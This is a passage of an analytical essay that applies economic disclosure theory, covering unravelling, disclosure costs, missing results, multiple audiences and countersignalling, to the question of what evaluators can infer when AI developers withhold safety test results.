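Milgrom had to exclude one equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says. The salesman then has no reason to say anything informative, so the buyer loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom considered this unreasonable because the buyer would have to disregard even precise and useful information. Something similar could still happen if an evaluator's decision never depends on test results. A regulator that approves every model, for example, gives developers no reason to report, so it should not infer anything from their silence.

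### The sceptical reading

Developers often give a vague result instead of staying silent, for example by saying that a model scored "at least 3". *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) defines a verifiable message as a set of possible results that must include the true one, and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) uses the same definition. On a scale from 1 to 5, "at least 3" is the set 3, 4, 5, and silence is the full set.

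A sceptical reader assumes the worst result consistent with what the developer said, taking "at least 3" to mean 3 and silence to mean 1. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six, a sceptical customer expects exactly six, since a seller with seven could have promised seven. If there is no label, the customer expects an empty box.

If readers assume the worst score consistent with a developer's statement, the developer has a reason to be precise. A truthful statement is always consistent with the actual score, so readers will never assume a better score than the actual one. The developer can get them to assume exactly that score by stating it. Suppose a developer announces that its model completed fewer than 25% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. If the real figure is 5%, a sceptical reader will still assume a figure just below 25%, and the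 model will seem much more dangerous than if the developer had reported the 5%.

Milgrom and Roberts asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that one party may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both which variables matter and what the party wants. Without such a decision-maker, competition does not generally bring out all the information either, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For instance, an evaluator who has never heard of tests for loss of control will not notice that a developer left them out, but a competitor that had tested the same model and wanted to discredit it might point out the omission.

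If something limits how much a developer can report, the sceptical reading of missing results becomes milder. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose a developer has eight comparable test scores and enters 90, 75 and 60 on a summary form with room for only three. The other five are at most 60. If scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, those five can be expected to average 30. If the form had room for all eight, the same omission would suggest that the missing scores were all 0. An evaluator should therefore find out whether a developer chose to leave results out or had to.

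### What each premise does in the proof

The proof rests on seven premises.

1. The developer has a result, and the evaluator knows that it does. Otherwise a developer with a low score can pass for one that has nothing to report. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests relaxing this but does not do so. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport. The receiver is still maximally sceptical in equilibrium and learns everything that the sender discovered, which does not include what the sender never looked into.

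2. The result is verifiable. Otherwise worse developers could copy a good report. Grossman notes that a doctor can document his rank in medical school, but that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. A developer's claim to have tested its model rigorously has the same weakness.

3. Reporting is free. The proof assumes that a developer gains by reporting even if its result is only slightly above the silent average. If reporting costs more than that small gain, the developer stays silent and the unravelling may stop there.

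4. The evaluator knows what the developer wants it to believe, and the developer's preference always runs in the same direction. A sceptical reader has to know which end of the scale is the bad one. If a developer might want to look either harmless or powerful, an evaluator cannot tell which result it would be most eager to hide.

5. Every improvement in the evaluator's estimate benefits the developer. Milgrom's buyer can always buy a little more, so being thought slightly better is always worth something. This premise fails for a regulator that can only approve or block a model. Titova and Zhang show that pooling can then survive only if each developer does at least as well as it would by revealing its result, and if the regulator's decision is right on average for the whole group.

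6. The evaluator draws the inference. If evaluators continue to treat silent developers as average, those with a 4 or a 5 report and those with a 1 or a 2 have no reason to. The receivers whom Jin and colleagues observed were often not sceptical enough.

7. The developer responds to incentives and expects the evaluator to be sceptical. The proof identifies a developer that would gain by reporting and concludes that it reports. This step fails if the developer does not act on the gain. It also fails if the developer misjudges how the evaluator will interpret silence, because the developer decides on the basis of the reaction it expects.

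None of these premises requires the evaluator to know the developer's record. Grossman stresses that the customers in his model need no experience with a seller, since they can work out from sellers' motives which of them would stay silent. An evaluator could therefore apply the argument to a developer's first model, but only if the evaluator has good reason to think that all seven premises hold for that developer.

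### Whether an evaluator should assume the worst

The proof shows that silence reveals the worst result in equilibrium, provided all its premises hold. Some of them may be false for a particular silent developer, so the proof alone does not justify assuming the worst about that developer.

In the example with five equally likely scores, unravelling stops after the first step if developers wrongly expect the evaluator to treat a silent developer as average. Developers with a 4 or a 5 report, and those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Those with a 3 expect to be treated as a 3 either way, so we can assume they stay silent too. An evaluator that knows the theory assumes that every silent developer has a 1, but the silent developers average 2, and two thirds of them have a score above 1. If the evaluator is buying a model and would be satisfied with a 2, it turns away two acceptable models for every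 bad one. The evaluator reasons correctly about incentives, but the developers did not anticipate that reasoning.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese model releases. An evaluator who assumed the worst every time would have to believe that about 95% of these models had the lowest possible result, including minor variants of models that did reasonably well. It is much more likely that some premises of the unravelling argument were false. Many of the developers may have had no result for a particular version, or may have expected no customer to think worse of them for staying silent. Under full unravelling, silence is common only if the worst result is common, so widespread silence is a reason to doubt that unravelling has taken place.

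An evaluator might still treat silence as the worst result as a matter of policy. Suppose the customer in the five-score example announces in advance that it will record every unreported score as a 1. Developers with a 2 or a 3 now gain by reporting, because they know how the customer will treat silence. The missing premise now holds, because developers that hear and believe the announcement expect a sceptical reader. Examiners similarly give no marks for a blank answer without concluding that the student knows nothing about the subject.

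The policy is hard to keep. Suppose a developer stays silent, and the customer has reason to believe that its model is probably a 2, which would be good enough to buy. The customer is then tempted to make an exception, and developers that foresee this will not take the announcement seriously. Milgrom's equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring the customer to act in its own interest after every report. Under full unravelling the problem never arises, because a silent developer's model is always a 1. When one of the premises fails, the evaluator needs a way to bind itself, such as a procurement rule that its staff cannot waive.

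Even a binding rule will not produce a report from a developer that has no result or would lose more by reporting than by accepting the lowest score. The 1 that such a developer receives may be unrelated to how good its models are. An evaluator that adopts the policy should keep its own estimate of a model's quality separate from the score it assigns. If it publishes only the assigned scores, readers may mistake a penalty for not reporting as a measurement of the model.

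## Adjusting for disclosure costs and missing results

Missing results and disclosure costs can both lift the silence belief P from the bottom of the scale. The equation of the disclosure game determines how far:

*P = the expected value of x, given that x is less than P + c*

Bertomeu and colleagues show that this equation contains three older theories, which differ only in the values that the disclosure cost c can take. If c is always zero, the equation gives full unravelling. If c is the same positive number for every developer, it gives the model of Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). If c is zero for some developers and infinite for the rest, it gives the missing-result model of *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988). A developer without a result is assigned an infinite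 cost because it stays silent whatever the evaluator believes.

Both models are easy to solve by hand if every result from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so that the evaluator expects 0.5 before the developer acts. (A result of 0.2 here is a score of 20 on the earlier scale. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named.)

### A fixed cost

Suppose every developer loses c by reporting. Developers with results below P + c then stay silent. Their results lie evenly between 0 and P + c, so they average half of P + c, and in equilibrium that average has to equal P:

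*P = (P + c) / 2, which gives P = c*

Developers therefore withhold results below 2c. When c is 0.1, the 20% of developers with results below 0.2 stay silent, and P is 0.1. A developer with exactly 0.2 gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by reporting, the same as by staying silent. A developer with 0.3 reports because it would get 0.2, and one with 0.15 stays silent because reporting would get it only 0.05. The silent developers' results average 0.1, which matches the evaluator's assumption, P.

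A disclosure cost of 0.1 silences developers with results up to 0.2 because each group that stays silent raises the average result among silent developers. If evaluators assumed that silence implied a result of 0, only developers with results below 0.1 would stay silent. Those results average 0.05, so evaluators would raise their estimate for silent developers to 0.05, and developers with results between 0.1 and 0.15 would then prefer silence too. That raises the average again, and the cutoff for staying silent keeps rising toward its limit of 0.2.

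The formula works while c is below one half. Above that, nobody reports, P is 0.5, and silence doesn't change the estimate. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general limit on c as the best possible result minus the average one. A developer with a perfect score gains at most that much by reporting when everybody else is silent.

The effect of c depends on its size relative to the spread of results. If all results lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the same cost of 0.1 stops every developer below 0.45 from reporting, which is 40% of developers instead of 20%. Developers gain little by reporting a safety test on which all models get similar scores, so a missing score on such a test is weaker evidence than a missing score on a test that separates models well. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, warns that such results depend on modelling details.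 Verrecchia had found that better-informed managers disclose more, and others had found the reverse.

Verrecchia also notes that a disclosure cost can fall over time, which would explain why firms delay news that must come out eventually. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and developers care only about the current estimate at each date, those with results above 0.6 report at once and those with results between 0.2 and 0.6 report later. The early reports average 0.8 and the late ones 0.4. For a developer that is still silent, P falls from 0.3 to 0.1, because only results below 0.2 are still worth withholding.

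### A result that may not exist

Dye wanted to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. A forecast of annual earnings, for example, may move the share price without helping a competitor. Disclosure costs of the kind that Jovanovic and Verrecchia assumed do not explain this silence well. But if investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast, they cannot tell a manager who is withholding a bad one from a manager who has none.

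Let u be the probability that a developer has no result, and assume that this has nothing to do with how its model would have scored. Reporting is free for the others, so they report anything above P. The silent developers are then a mixture. A fraction u of all developers have no result and would have averaged 0.5 on the test. A further fraction, (1 − u) × P, have results below P, which average P/2. The average of the whole group has to equal P:

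*P = [u × 1/2 + (1 − u) × P × P/2] / [u + (1 − u) × P]*

Multiplying out gives (1 − u)P² + 2uP − u = 0, and the positive solution is

*P = √u / (1 + √u)*

If u is 0.25, its square root is 0.5 and P is 1/3. One quarter of developers have no result. One third of the rest, or another quarter of all developers, have results below 1/3 and hide them. Half of all developers are therefore silent. Half of the silent developers have results, which average 1/6, and the others have no result but would be expected to average 1/2. The average across both groups is 1/3, which equals P, so the belief is correct.

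In this example, suppose a model is bad if it would score below 0.5. A developer with a bad model stays silent with probability 0.75, because it either has no result or hides one below 1/3. It still reports a result between 1/3 and 0.5. A developer with a good model stays silent only if it has no result, which happens with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 3, which raises the probability of a bad model from 50% to 75%.

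Even a small chance that a developer has no result can let many others withhold bad ones. With these evenly spread results, the share of developers who are silent is √u. If one developer in 100 has no result (u = 0.01), ten in 100 are silent, and nine of those ten are withholding a result. The belief P is then about 0.09.

An evaluator who learns that a silent developer holds a result should lower the estimate, from 1/3 to 1/6 when u is 0.25. A credible statement by an insider that the company ran the test, such as Dan Hendrycks's post about Grok 4, can justify this reduction even if it contains no scores. But 1/6 is correct only if the developer did not expect the evaluator to find out. Otherwise, it could not have hoped to pass for a developer without a result, and unravelling would have applied.

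A later report can also show that an earlier silence was deliberate. Jung and Kwon point out that managers may release information they had withheld when investors learn bad news from another source and fear something worse than the truth. Suppose a developer with a result of 0.25 stays silent because P is higher, at 1/3. An outside tester then publishes an alarming finding, and the estimate falls to 0.1. The developer now gains by publishing its 0.25, and if the test predates its silence, evaluators can see that it withheld the result.

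Assuming that missing results are unrelated to quality may be too generous to AI developers, because they can skip tests they expect to go badly. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this by letting the probability of a missing result depend on x. If u is still 25% overall, but only models that would score below 0.5 go untested, P falls from 0.33 to 0.21.

### Telling a cost from a missing result

The same rate of silence can justify different beliefs. Both of the following cases produce silence from one developer in five.

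| | Fixed cost, c = 0.1 | Missing result, u = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent developers | 20% | 20% |
| Silence belief P | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Silent developers that hold a result | all | 80% |
| Silent developers whose models score, or would score, above 0.5 | none | 10% |

An evaluator who only counts reports cannot tell whether a developer is silent because of disclosure costs or because it has no results, so the evaluator needs to know something about the developer. Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the likelier explanation when managers plainly have the information, for example when they redact contracts that they must file. Missing results are a better explanation for silence about clinical trials, because outsiders don't know when trial results arrive and a company with a secure monopoly has few secrets to protect. If an AI developer has confirmed that it ran an internal cyberattack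 test, disclosure costs are the likelier explanation, as with the redacted contracts. A minor version of an open model with no documentation may be more like the clinical trials, since the results may not exist.

Disclosure costs and missing results can affect the same developer, but their effects do not simply add up. When u is 0.25, a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the share of silent developers from 50% to 58% but raises P only from 0.333 to 0.341, because the newly silent developers have results between 0.33 and 0.44, close to the average of those already silent.

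More generally, P barely moves because the equilibrium belief in the missing-result model is, as Smith notes, the lowest that any disclosure policy could justify. When u is 0.25, silent developers would average at least 1/3 even if developers withheld more or fewer results than the theory predicts. An evaluator who trusts the estimate of u and the assumption that missing results are unrelated to quality can therefore use P as a floor without knowing how developers with results decide whether to disclose them.

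### What a report costs an AI developer

The disclosure cost c is measured in the same units as the evaluator's estimate. If a developer would accept an estimate 0.1 lower to avoid publishing, c is 0.1. An evaluator can't look c up in the developer's accounts, but can ask what a report would reveal and whether the resulting loss depends on the result.

| Cost | What the developer loses by reporting | How the loss is likely to vary |
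|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | Readers may learn how to obtain dangerous help from the model | Larger for worse results |
| Leaked test items | Test questions may enter training data, and the developer has to write new ones | Similar for all results |
| Trade secrets | Competitors may copy a method | Often larger for better results |
| Liability | Plaintiffs and regulators may use the result | Larger for worse results |
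| Staff time | Employees have to check and write up the report | Small, and similar for all results |

Most of these costs depend heavily on what the evaluator asked for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive. Neither concern applies much to a single percentage. If the disclosure cost is 0.3 for a full transcript and 0.05 for a percentage, the fixed-cost formula gives P = 0.3 when the developer refuses to share the transcript and P = 0.05 when it refuses to share the percentage.

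The evaluator can also reduce the cost of disclosure. *Expanding External Access* suggests that developers redact sensitive details that are not central to the results, limit high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security, or use non-disclosure agreements. A developer that refuses to share results even on those terms has a weaker excuse, so P should be lower than after a refusal to publish.

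General appeals to secrecy need similar scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies have legitimate reasons to limit information about training data, including intellectual property and model security. But a test score usually reveals far less about how a company built its model than a description of the training data would.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists reputational risk among the dangers of publishing an assessment, alongside security, intellectual property and legal risk. But c excludes whatever readers conclude about the result, and including the embarrassment of a bad score in c would excuse developers for hiding what the evaluator wants to know. The same work describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that makes roughly the right distinction. Developers could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally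 privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact findings merely because they are unfavourable.

### Costs that rise as the result gets worse

Reporting results should cost a developer more when its model is more dangerous, because the report creates more liability and reveals more hazardous detail. Suppose the cost is 0.2 × (1 − x), so that a perfect result costs nothing to report and the worst costs 0.2. The average cost is 0.1, as in the earlier example.

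A developer who reports gets x − 0.2 × (1 − x), or 1.2x − 0.2. At the boundary this equals P, which is half the boundary value, so the boundary is about 0.29 and P is about 0.14. With the constant cost, they were 0.2 and 0.1. More developers stay silent here because the cost is highest for those who had least to gain from reporting.

Large costs have the opposite effect on the amount of reporting. A constant cost of 0.5 stops every developer from reporting. A cost of 1 − x, where x is the developer's result, also averages 0.5, but developers with results above 2/3 still report because their costs are low. Silence then lowers the evaluator's estimate from 0.5 to 1/3, whereas under the constant cost the estimate stays at 0.5.

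Whether the cost of reporting depends on the result matters most when a developer explains its refusal. Suppose the developer proves that reporting would be very expensive. If the cost is unrelated to the result, this proof makes the refusal more excusable and raises P. For example, raising a constant cost c from 0.1 to 0.3 raises P by 0.2. But if the cost is 0.2 × (1 − x), a developer that proves it would lose 0.18 has also proved that its result, x, is 0.1. Similarly, a developer that says its findings are too dangerous to publish has revealed something about them, unless it would say the same about harmless findings.

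### Costs that are highest for good results

Trade secrets can produce the opposite pattern, because competitors may most want to understand the best result. Smith stresses how good news affects rivals. Publishing it helps a firm twice if the firm's technical progress discourages them, but the firm has a reason to hide news that would attract new rivals. He cites Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 work on equilibria in which firms disclose only moderate results.

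A similar pattern appears if developers lose nothing by reporting results up to 0.8, but any report above 0.8 would reveal a method that they refuse to give up. Developers then report results between P and 0.8 and stay silent about the rest, and the equation gives a P of about 0.43. Silence therefore lowers the expected result from 0.5 to about 0.43, but it raises the chance of a result above 0.8 from 20% to about 32%, and very bad results also become more likely.

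Silence cannot raise the expected result if reporting benefits a developer only by improving the estimate. Such a developer reports only results of at least P + c, so every reported result is at least as good as P. The estimate beforehand is an average of the reported results and P, so it cannot be lower than P, the estimate after silence.

The inference reverses fully only if something also makes developers report bad results. In the model, this is a negative disclosure cost, such as a penalty for hiding them. Suppose a strict law forces developers to report everything below 0.3, while trade secrets still keep them from reporting anything above 0.8. Silent developers then have results between 0.3 and P or above 0.8, and P is about 0.63. Silence is now a good sign, because developers with the worst results would have had to report them.

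When a developer has promised to report risks privately to a government, its silence can be informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aims to share information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If the developer reliably did so, an authority that had heard nothing could be somewhat reassured. But the promise is much weaker than that, because the developer decides whether the condition holds and makes sharing subject to confidentiality and proprietary concerns. The public can infer even less, because the developer's framework contains no commitment to publish evaluation reports.

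### Positive costs that do not stop unravelling

Bertomeu and colleagues show that disclosure costs don't always stop unravelling, though textbook accounts often assume that any cost will. If the worst possible result is 0, full reporting is an equilibrium whenever no developer's cost exceeds its own result. Evaluators would then assume that a developer who didn't report had the worst result, so even a developer with a poor result does at least as well by reporting.

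Suppose the disclosure cost is 30% of the result. A developer with result x keeps 0.7x by reporting, so those with x below P/0.7 would stay silent. Their average result would be P/1.4, which is less than P, so no positive P can satisfy the equation. All developers report, although their average cost is 0.15. A constant cost of 0.15 would have silenced 30% of them. The outcomes differ because the proportional cost is close to zero for the worst results, so developers with those results can't use it to justify silence.

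Unravelling can also happen despite a constant disclosure cost if very bad results are common enough. Bertomeu and colleagues use the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve whose tails shrink exponentially but never end. In their example, if developers withhold everything below some negative boundary, the average withheld result is always 1 below that boundary. A developer at the boundary therefore gains 1 by reporting, before the cost c, so it reports if c is less than 1. The same is true at every lower boundary, so no result is bad enough to withhold. This example needs a scale with no worst value, so it might suit estimated financial damage from an incident, but it cannot describe a percentage score.

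Unravelling can still fail when the scale has no end. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* studies people who can pay to prove how recent their information is, which can be arbitrarily old. As information ages, the difference in value between it and slightly older information shrinks towards zero. Any positive cost therefore prevents full disclosure, because the difference eventually becomes too small to be worth paying for.

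Bertomeu and colleagues describe another route to full revelation that seems less plausible for AI developers. Suppose a report costs 0.5 and a developer's result is only 0.3. The developer could visibly spend 0.3 on something that proves nothing, and the evaluator could treat the amount spent as the result. Spending less would lower the estimate by the same amount, so the developer has no reason to deviate. But the developer is left with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would naturally settle on such an outcome.

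Firms can also be more willing to report information when investors might misread it. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models firms that pay to disclose information to investors, who interpret it with random error. The weakest firms that disclose benefit from this error because investors partly confuse them with better ones.

In an extreme version of the uniform example, the evaluator can see that a developer has reported but cannot understand the report at all. Every reporting developer then gets the average estimate for those who report. That average is 0.5 above the average for silent developers, wherever the boundary between the two groups lies, so every developer reports if c is below 0.5. At a cost of 0.4, 80% would have stayed silent if the evaluator were competent. Every developer may therefore report even when the evaluator learns nothing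 from the reports.

In the paper, both the results and the errors follow normal distributions. Small positive costs then lead to full disclosure, and larger ones generally allow two equilibria. In the equilibrium with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. This is because the firm at the boundary between disclosing and staying silent must gain exactly as much from disclosing as it pays, and it gains most when only firms with extremely bad news are silent. This may help explain why, as Bertomeu and colleagues note, empirical measures of these costs do not consistently predict how much firms disclose.

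### Several equilibria with the same costs

An evaluator who knows the distribution of results and the cost of reporting may still be unable to deduce P. Suppose reporting costs a developer 60% of its result. Full reporting is an equilibrium, because every developer keeps 40% of its result by reporting and would get 0 by staying silent. Universal silence is also an equilibrium, because P is then 0.5 and even a developer with a perfect result would keep only 0.4 by reporting. The evaluator can infer a result of 0 from silence only in the first equilibrium, since in the second every developer is silent whatever its result.

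Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a constant disclosure cost of 3 and three equilibria. Two thirds of the firms come from a group with values typically around 7.4, and one third from a more varied group with values typically around 2.7. Depending on the equilibrium, outsiders expect silent firms to have an average value of about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. The researchers don't report what share of firms stays silent in each equilibrium, but their distribution implies about 34%, 43% and 97%, respectively.

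In the equilibrium at 2.9, almost all the silent firms come from the weaker group. The low belief about silent firms leads the stronger firms to disclose despite the cost, which keeps the belief low. In the equilibrium at 5.8, nearly all firms are silent, including many strong ones, which keeps the belief high. In the middle equilibrium, a higher cost unexpectedly leads to more disclosure.

To choose between equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues imagine a silent firm proposing a new interpretation of its silence. If the current belief is 2.9, the firm could ask investors to assume 5.8 instead. This would benefit the firms that would get less than 5.8 by disclosing. Those firms average 5.8, so the proposal is credible, which undermines the lower equilibrium. Applied generally, the argument selects the equilibrium in which investors think most highly of silent firms and the fewest firms disclose.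 It also rules out full reporting whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists.

This selection rule favours firms. Smith shows that firms that disclose in both equilibria do equally well in each, while all other firms do better in the one with less disclosure. An AI evaluator need not accept the proposed interpretation and may have announced a stricter one. Observed behaviour is a better guide when it is available. For example, if 97% of comparable developers are silent, the evaluator would be wrong to use a belief that is correct only when 34% are silent.

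### Costs that the evaluator cannot observe

If all developers face the same known cost, none reports a result below the boundary. Real companies do publish bad news, and differences in their costs can partly explain why. Suppose half the developers can report for free and half would lose 0.4 by reporting, and the evaluator cannot tell which is which. The equation gives a P of about 0.28. Developers with no cost report results above 0.28, while the others report only results above 0.68.

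A developer with a result of 0.3 may therefore report while another with 0.6 stays silent. If all developers had faced the average cost of 0.2, none would have reported a result below 0.4. Uncertainty about costs thus leads to some low results being reported, although the share of developers that stay silent rises from 40% to 48%. Bertomeu and colleagues find the same overall effect when costs follow a normal distribution, provided that the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty large enough. Results at the very bottom of the scale are reported only if some developers have a negative cost, for example because they fear a penalty for concealment or want a reputation for candour.

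The researchers estimated such costs from 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could forecast their own earnings. The published forecasts were on average 0.21 standard deviations better than analysts expected, but many were worse. The estimated disclosure cost averaged 1.77 standard deviations and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.04. If the costs are normally distributed, as the method assumes, about a third of them are negative. A company's silence implied earnings only 0.11 standard deviations below expectations.

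That estimate assumes that the cost of disclosing a forecast is unrelated to the news in it. When Bertomeu and colleagues dropped this assumption, they could no longer identify a single set of costs from the data, because different combinations of costs and earnings prospects could produce similar forecasts. An evaluator estimating AI developers' disclosure costs would face the same problem, since liability and trade secrets both make the cost depend on the result.

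## Adjusting for a developer with more than one audience

A high score on a cyberattack test may alarm a regulator and impress an investor, so an evaluator may not know which results the developer would rather hide. Unravelling follows the order in which the developer wants the evaluator to believe the results, and this need not be the order of the scores. (In the next example, "high" means more dangerous, whoever might welcome it.)

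### A regulator and an investor

Suppose a model's dangerous capability is low, middle or high, all equally likely. Every developer most wants the evaluator to believe "middle", since a moderately capable model sells well and attracts few restrictions. But a developer that fears regulators would rather the evaluator believe "low" than "high", while one that seeks investors has the opposite preference. The values in the table are invented.

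| The evaluator believes | Value to a regulator-fearing developer | Value to an investor-seeking developer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator who knows that the developer fears regulators can apply ordinary unravelling. Developers with a middle result report first, then those with a low one, so only those with a high result stay silent. If the evaluator knows that the developer is seeking investors, the same reasoning shows that a silent developer has a low result.

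Suppose the evaluator cannot tell which kind of developer it faces and gives probability *a* to a regulator-fearing one, whatever the model's capability. In one equilibrium, regulator-fearing developers hide only "high" results and investor-seeking developers hide only "low" ones. One third of developers are then silent. A share *a* of these silent developers have a high result and the rest have a low one, so the evaluator can rule out "middle" and should put the probability of "high" at *a*.

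To check the equilibrium, assume that when the evaluator is uncertain, the outcome is worth to the developer the average of the table's values, weighted by the evaluator's probabilities. Silence is then worth (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 0 = 1 − *a* to a regulator-fearing developer and *a* to an investor-seeking one.

| Developer | Capability | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
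| Regulator-fearing | Low | 1 | 1 − *a* | Report |
| Regulator-fearing | Middle | 2 | 1 − *a* | Report |
| Regulator-fearing | High | 0 | 1 − *a* | Stay silent |
| Investor-seeking | Low | 0 | *a* | Stay silent |
| Investor-seeking | Middle | 2 | *a* | Report |
| Investor-seeking | High | 1 | *a* | Report |

For any *a* between 0 and 1, no developer gains by switching. Vague statements do not help either if the evaluator takes "not high" to mean low and "not low" to mean high.

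If developers can only report exactly or stay silent, no other equilibrium exists. A developer with a middle result gets 2 by reporting, and silence could match that only if the evaluator were sure that silence meant "middle". Every other developer would then stay silent too, so the evaluator's belief would be wrong.

The likelihood ratio of silence for a high result against any other is 2*a* / (1 − *a*), so the strength of the evidence depends only on *a*. When *a* is 0.8, the ratio is 8, and silence raises the probability of "high" from 33% to 80%. When *a* is one third, the ratio is 1, so silence leaves the probability of "high" unchanged, though it doubles the probability of "low".

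The average can be misleading because it can stay the same when silence makes a "high" result more likely. If the three results count as 0, 50 and 100 and *a* is one half, the evaluator expects 50 both before and after silence, but the probability of "high" rises from one third to one half. That increase matters to a regulator who worries mainly about the most dangerous models.

Real developers usually care about both audiences. Suppose a developer gives weight *w* to the regulator-fearing values and 1 − *w* to the investor-seeking ones. A low result is worth *w* to the developer, a middle one 2, and a high one 1 − *w*. It hides "high" if *w* is above one half and "low" if *w* is below one half, so *a* becomes the probability that the developer cares more about regulators than about investors. If the evaluator knew *w*, it could again infer the result from silence.

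### When full revelation survives

Full revelation is impossible in the two-audience example because no single interpretation of silence would make every developer report. The evaluator would have to treat silence as proof of a high result to make a developer that fears regulators report a high result, and as proof of a low result to make a developer that seeks investors report a low one.

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, turned this kind of check into a general method. In their method, an arrow runs from one type of sender to another whenever the first would gain if readers mistook it for the second. A type includes everything the sender knows privately, such as its result and its audience. The worst-case type in a group is one that no other member wants to imitate. If the arrows never form a loop, every finite group has a worst-case type,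 and a sceptical reader can attribute any vague message to the worst-case type among those that could have sent it. Full revelation is then possible as long as each type can prove, with a message of its own, that it belongs to a group in which it is the worst case.

The two-audience example contains a loop. A developer that fears regulators and has a high result would gain if the evaluator mistook it for one that seeks investors and has a low result, and the second developer would gain from being mistaken for the first.

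Full revelation can work even if a developer doesn't want the highest possible estimate. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, replaced that condition with weaker ones, which cover all the preferences that Crawford and Sobel had assumed for cheap talk. Suppose each developer wants the evaluator to overestimate its score by exactly 10 points. If results are verifiable, the sceptical reading still works, because a developer that scored 40 prefers an estimate of 40 to one of 0.

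Mathis (2008) restates the conditions in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*. The sender's and receiver's ideal responses must both rise with the result. The gap between them must either keep the same sign or change sign in the direction that makes senders with low results want to seem lower and senders with high results want to seem higher.

For instance, a developer with a score of 40 might want the evaluator to believe 35, to look harmless, while one with a score of 60 might want it to believe 65, to look formidable. If the evaluator takes silence to mean 50, its estimate is 15 points from what either developer wants it to believe. Reporting the true score reduces that gap to 5 points. If preferences follow this pattern across the scale, every developer with a score other than 50 reports. A refusal then indicates a middling result, which the evaluator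 could rule out in the two-audience example.

Sometimes a reader can also restore full revelation by responding in a way that every sender dislikes. Hagenbach and colleagues describe a receiver who chooses between two policies or keeps the status quo, without knowing which policy the sender favours. Silence has no worst-case type in this game, but the sender can still reveal everything in equilibrium if the sender likes the status quo less than either policy and the receiver prefers the status quo to picking a policy at random.

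A regulator in the two-audience example could also get every developer to report by blocking any model without a reported result. If both kinds of developer value a blocked model at −1, they would all report, because every report is worth at least 0 to them. This works only if developers expect the regulator to carry out the threat.

### Countersignalling

A developer may also stay silent because its audience has other information about it. Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To described this behaviour in 2002 and called it countersignalling. People of middling quality advertise their quality to avoid being mistaken for low-quality people, while the best people do not, because they expect the audience's other information to set them apart.

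Suppose that models are weak, middling or excellent, with quality scores of 0, 60 and 100. A developer's payoff is the score the audience expects its model to have, minus 5 if it reports. The audience also sees an independent test that every excellent model passes, half of the middling ones pass, and every weak one fails. If only middling developers report, the audience assumes that a silent developer's model is excellent if it passes and weak if it fails. A middling developer gets 55 by reporting and would average 50 by staying silent. An excellent one gets 100 by staying silent and would get 95 by reporting. A weak one gets 0 by staying silent and would get −5 by reporting. No developer can therefore do better by changing its choice.

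The same numbers also allow a more familiar equilibrium, in which excellent developers report too because the audience would assume that a developer that passed but stayed silent was middling. *Withholding Verifiable Information* cites a 2018 study by Bederson and colleagues as field evidence that high and low types can behave alike while those in between behave differently.

What an audience can infer from a countersignalling silence depends on what else it knows. A customer who has seen the independent test can tell an excellent model from a weak one. An evaluator who has not seen it knows only that the model is either excellent or weak, and the probability that it is weak has risen from one third to one half. Countersignalling is therefore a reasonable explanation for a missing score on an ordinary coding benchmark that anyone can run on a public model, but a poor one for a missing result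 on an internal cyberattack test, because outsiders seldom have a substitute for that result.

### Developers that prefer an uninformed reader

In some dealings, a developer gains nothing by reporting its exact result, whatever that result is. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders who never strictly gain from revealing everything, such as a buyer facing a monopolist. If the buyer proves exactly how much the product is worth to her, the monopolist charges that amount, and she gains nothing from the purchase.

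Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the product costs nothing to make. If every buyer stays silent, the monopolist's best price is 50, and a buyer who values the product at 90 gains 40. If she revealed her value, the monopolist would charge her 90 and she would gain nothing, so universal silence is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if the monopolist responds to silence with a price of 100.

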